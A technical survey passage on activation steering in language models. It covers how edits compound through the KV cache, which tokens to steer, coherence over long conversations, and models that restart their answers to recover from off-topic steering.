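Suppose an experimenter adds a vector between layers 10 and 11 at token 5. The cache entries for that token in layers 1 to 10 don't change, but layers 11 and above compute theirs from the edited stream. At token 6, the heads in those layers read the edited entries. If the experimenter adds the vector at token 6 too, the stream after layer 11 contains the newly added vector plus whatever that layer's heads copied from token 5, and layer 12 computes its cache entries from both. The edited entries stay in the cache even after the experimenter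 stops adding the vector.

A toy network shows how large this effect can get. The prompt has 100 tokens, and each edit adds a push of 1. One later attention layer attends equally to all tokens so far, including the current one, and adds half of their average push.

| Tokens edited | Push at 1st new token | Push at 100th new token | Push at 900th new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
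| New tokens only | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| Both | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The effect of a prompt edit fades as unedited tokens take up more of the attention. It would fade more slowly with several attention layers, because new tokens would pass on some of that effect. Editing only the new tokens produces a push that grows with the length of the text but never exceeds 1.5, because attention weights sum to one and the layer therefore averages the stored pushes instead of adding them. A second such layer would raise the bottom row to 2.25, so in this network the number of layers after the edit limits the total, however long the text becomes.

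Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) argue in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that repeated edits compound over both layers and time steps. They offer this as an intuition, and the toy network suggests that the cache alone need not cause runaway growth over time. Generated text can cause it, because an edit changes which word the model writes, and that word becomes part of the input for everything that follows, starting at the first layer. For instance, the model may be more likely to write a phrase a third time once it has occurred twice.

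Edits also change the keys, which affects where later tokens attend. *DISCO* (2025) proves that adding the same vector to every key leaves the attention weights unchanged, because all the scores shift by the same amount and the softmax cancels the shift. If only the new tokens' keys shift, the balance of attention between prompt and response can change. For example, raising the new tokens' scores by 1 makes each weigh 2.7 times as much as before relative to a prompt token. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik argue in *Don't Lose Focus* that this kind of change in attention is a main reason steering harms reasoning and retrieval.

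### Editing the prompt, the new tokens or both

The usable strength depends heavily on which tokens the experimenter edits. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists the largest multipliers used in its experiments:

| Tokens edited | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All new tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

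If only the number of edits mattered, steering every new token should have needed a much lower limit than steering one prompt token. The low limits for whole prompts suggest that disturbing how the model processes the question does more harm. But these limits are the ends of the ranges the researchers chose to test, so they only roughly indicate where the text breaks down.

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last prompt token, or that token and the next four, then let the model continue unedited. Across four models and five tasks, these short edits often kept much of the effect of steering throughout generation and did less harm to general ability, although steering throughout sometimes gave stronger control.

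One edit can replace many if it is strong enough. Let λ be the strength of an edit repeated over a set of tokens. Zhu and Zhu show that a single edit at token j has about the same effect on a head's output if its strength is

β = λ × (total attention on the edited tokens) / (attention on token j)

If the edited tokens together receive 10% of the attention and token j receives 2%, a single edit at token j must be five times as strong to match the effect of continuous steering. The match is exact only if the edits leave the attention weights unchanged. In OLMo 3 7B, this strength gave the closest match of those tested. It may not be the best strength to use, because matching the effect of continuous steering may also reproduce its harm.

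Refusing harmful requests is an easy case for a short edit, because a response that begins with "Sorry" will probably go on to refuse. A harder task was to control whether the model put its final answer to a maths problem in a box after writing out its reasoning. Short edits worked there too, even though the steering had stopped long before the final answer. Zhu and Zhu do not determine whether the cached states or the generated text carried the effect that far.

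Training a vector to act on only a few prompt tokens also helps. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the strength and direction of such vectors together. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, these vectors outperformed ones that act on the whole sequence.

Another option is to keep steering but skip some tokens. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, describe how a push carries over from one token to the next with

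s(t+1) = φ s(t) + (1 − φ) s₀ + g m(t) + noise

where s(t) is the amount of the wanted direction in the stream at token t, s₀ is its usual level, φ is the share that persists, and g is the effect of steering one token. The switch m(t) is 1 if the experimenter steers token t and 0 if not. Steering every token moves the average level to g / (1 − φ) above s₀. With φ = 0.8 and g = 1, that is 5, five times the effect of a single push. The total levels off because the model assumes that φ is below 1.

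In this model, steering half the tokens gives half the shift, but in the experiments, steering about half of them kept 89% to 92% of the full effect on fear and sadness in the text. Either some tokens matter much more than others, or the classifier that scored the emotions was already close to its maximum. When the experimenters could steer only a few tokens, choosing them by either of two selection rules had two to three times the effect of choosing at random.

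One rule steers the tokens that have the least of the wanted direction. The other also depends on recent tokens, and steers more often when they have stayed below a target. This second rule applies feedback control from token to token, as Nguyen, Pham and colleagues applied it from layer to layer. Steering Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity at every token raised the perplexity of its answers to ordinary instructions from 23.0 to 41.2. Steering a random half of the tokens raised it to 30.2, and steering the half chosen by the feedback rule raised it to 23.9.

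### Long conversations

Chat software can keep the KV cache from one turn to the next, so edited entries from the first reply may still be there at the tenth. In *Prompt–Activation Duality* (2026), Kang, Liu and colleagues call this KV-cache contamination and blame it for a loss of coherence that single-reply tests don't detect. Their project page, *Improving Activation Steering*, reports that a model controlled only by a prompt stayed stable in the same conversations, so conversation length alone can't explain the decline.

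Gated Cropped Attention-Delta steering (GCAD) copies what a system prompt, the set of standing instructions at the start of a conversation, does. An attention head's output is a sum over tokens, so GCAD can separate out the part that comes from the system prompt. It derives a steering signal from this part and adds it at the attention outputs, with a gate that varies its use from token to token. The edits are smaller than an ordinary steering vector, and later layers can process them as they would the effect of a real prompt.

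When used to steer personality traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GCAD reduced average coherence drift from −18.6 with ordinary steering to −1.9, and raised trait expression at turn ten from 78.0% to 93.1%. But GCAD changes the source, size, location and timing of the edit all at once, so this large improvement doesn't show that cache contamination was the problem. GCAD's edits also enter the residual stream, and from there the cache entries of later layers. The steered model's earlier replies stay in the conversation too, and could lower coherence even with a clean cache. Recomputing the cache from the same text without the edit would separate these two possible causes.

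A second experiment suggests that the vector itself matters a great deal. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B and kept the cache throughout. Their method, CCS, starts from a difference of averages, much as CAA does, and removes directions along which unrelated concepts also vary. The table gives the percentage of replies that expressed the requested concept and the percentage that were at least somewhat fluent, averaged over the first three and last three turns:

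| Method | Concept, first turns | Concept, last turns | Fluent, first turns | Fluent, last turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 51 | 50 | 65 | 13 |
| Activation transport | 66 | 59 | 83 | 76 |
| CCS | 95 | 98 | 98 | 83 |
| System prompt | 91 | 71 | 100 | 100 |
| No steering | 2 | 2 | 100 | 100 |

CAA and CCS both add a vector to the residual stream at the same layer, and both leave edited entries in the cache, but only CAA collapsed, mostly into repetition. So leaving edits in the cache isn't enough by itself to ruin a steered conversation, and neither is editing the residual stream. However, about a third of CAA's replies were already not fluent at the start. The researchers also tuned the strength separately for each method and concept, and ran only 30 conversations per method.

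Conditional edits are another way to limit compounding. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. They compared adding a fixed vector with two conditional edits. The first, a clamp, raises a token's value along the desired direction to a target, but only if the value is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0 and a target of 3, it raises a token at −2 by 5 and leaves a token at 1 unchanged. The second reflects a value below the threshold to the other side, so −2 becomes 2. Neither edit pushes a token further if earlier edits have already moved it past the threshold.

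All three edits restored the wanted trait throughout the conversations. Over ten turns of emotional support, coherence fell with the fixed vector but not with the conditional edits. Coherence did not fall with any of the three over five turns of questions about a concealed mistake. The fixed vector produced the most repetition in both tests. This is consistent with the idea that the effects of a constant edit build up over many tokens, though the two tests differ in subject as well as length.

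Belitsky and colleagues avoid repeated edits by editing the cache once. After the model has read the prompt, they add vectors to the stored keys and values of one token at every layer. They argue that this eliminates amplification, because no layer processes the stored entries again. However, every new token attends to the edited entries at each layer and stores the result in its own entries, so the effect could still build up. On four reasoning tests with six small models, the cache edit scored higher than ordinary steering in 19 of 24 cases, mostly by a few points or less. Those tests measure accuracy on single questions, so they provide little evidence about long conversations.

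### Models that return to the question

A model can sometimes recover mid-response while the edits continue. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) call this endogenous steering resistance (ESR) in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models to explain things such as how to organise a closet, and at every new token they added the direction of an SAE feature unrelated to the question. They set the strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. A judge model counted a new attempt only if the response explicitly started again, for instance with "wait, that's not right".

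With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of about 4,900 responses, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models (2B, 9B and 27B) recovered in under 1% of responses. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by listing body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and gave a second explanation that scored 75 but still contained a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

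The comparison between models is less secure than it appears from the numbers. The SAE for the 70-billion-parameter model came from layer 50, but the researchers added its directions at layer 33 because recovery was clearer there. They acknowledge that choosing the layer after seeing results could introduce bias. Layer 33 is 41% of the way through that model, whereas three of the four smaller models were edited about 60% of the way through, so model size, training and the depth of the edit could all contribute to the difference.

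McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in the recovery. They found 26 whose activity differed between questions paired with their own answers and questions paired with answers to other questions. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce either rate. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries still occur without them. Some of the 26 were more active on matching answers, and removing only those also reduced restarts, so the features are not all simply detectors of off-topic text.

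Reading the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the steering itself. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the opening of a derailed response to continue, it started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's, so steering makes recovery harder.

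It is less clear what keeps the model on topic afterwards. On a separate relevance score, steered text averaged 8.7 on its own, 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage, and 54.5 when it followed a natural restart. The researchers conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. However, they count a restart as an ESR episode only if it improved the answer, so the natural-restart group was probably selected in part for good continuations.

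ESR differs from self-repair, which happens within a single forward pass. ESR takes many passes, and the generated text largely triggers it. McKenzie and colleagues contrast ESR with the Hydra effect but don't test whether the two are connected. They suggest that an earlier edit leaves more layers to correct the push, which may be why recovery was clearer at layer 33. If so, repair within each pass could make it easier for the model to stay on topic after a restart. Researchers could test this by comparing how much of the push reaches the last layer in responses that recover and in those that don't.
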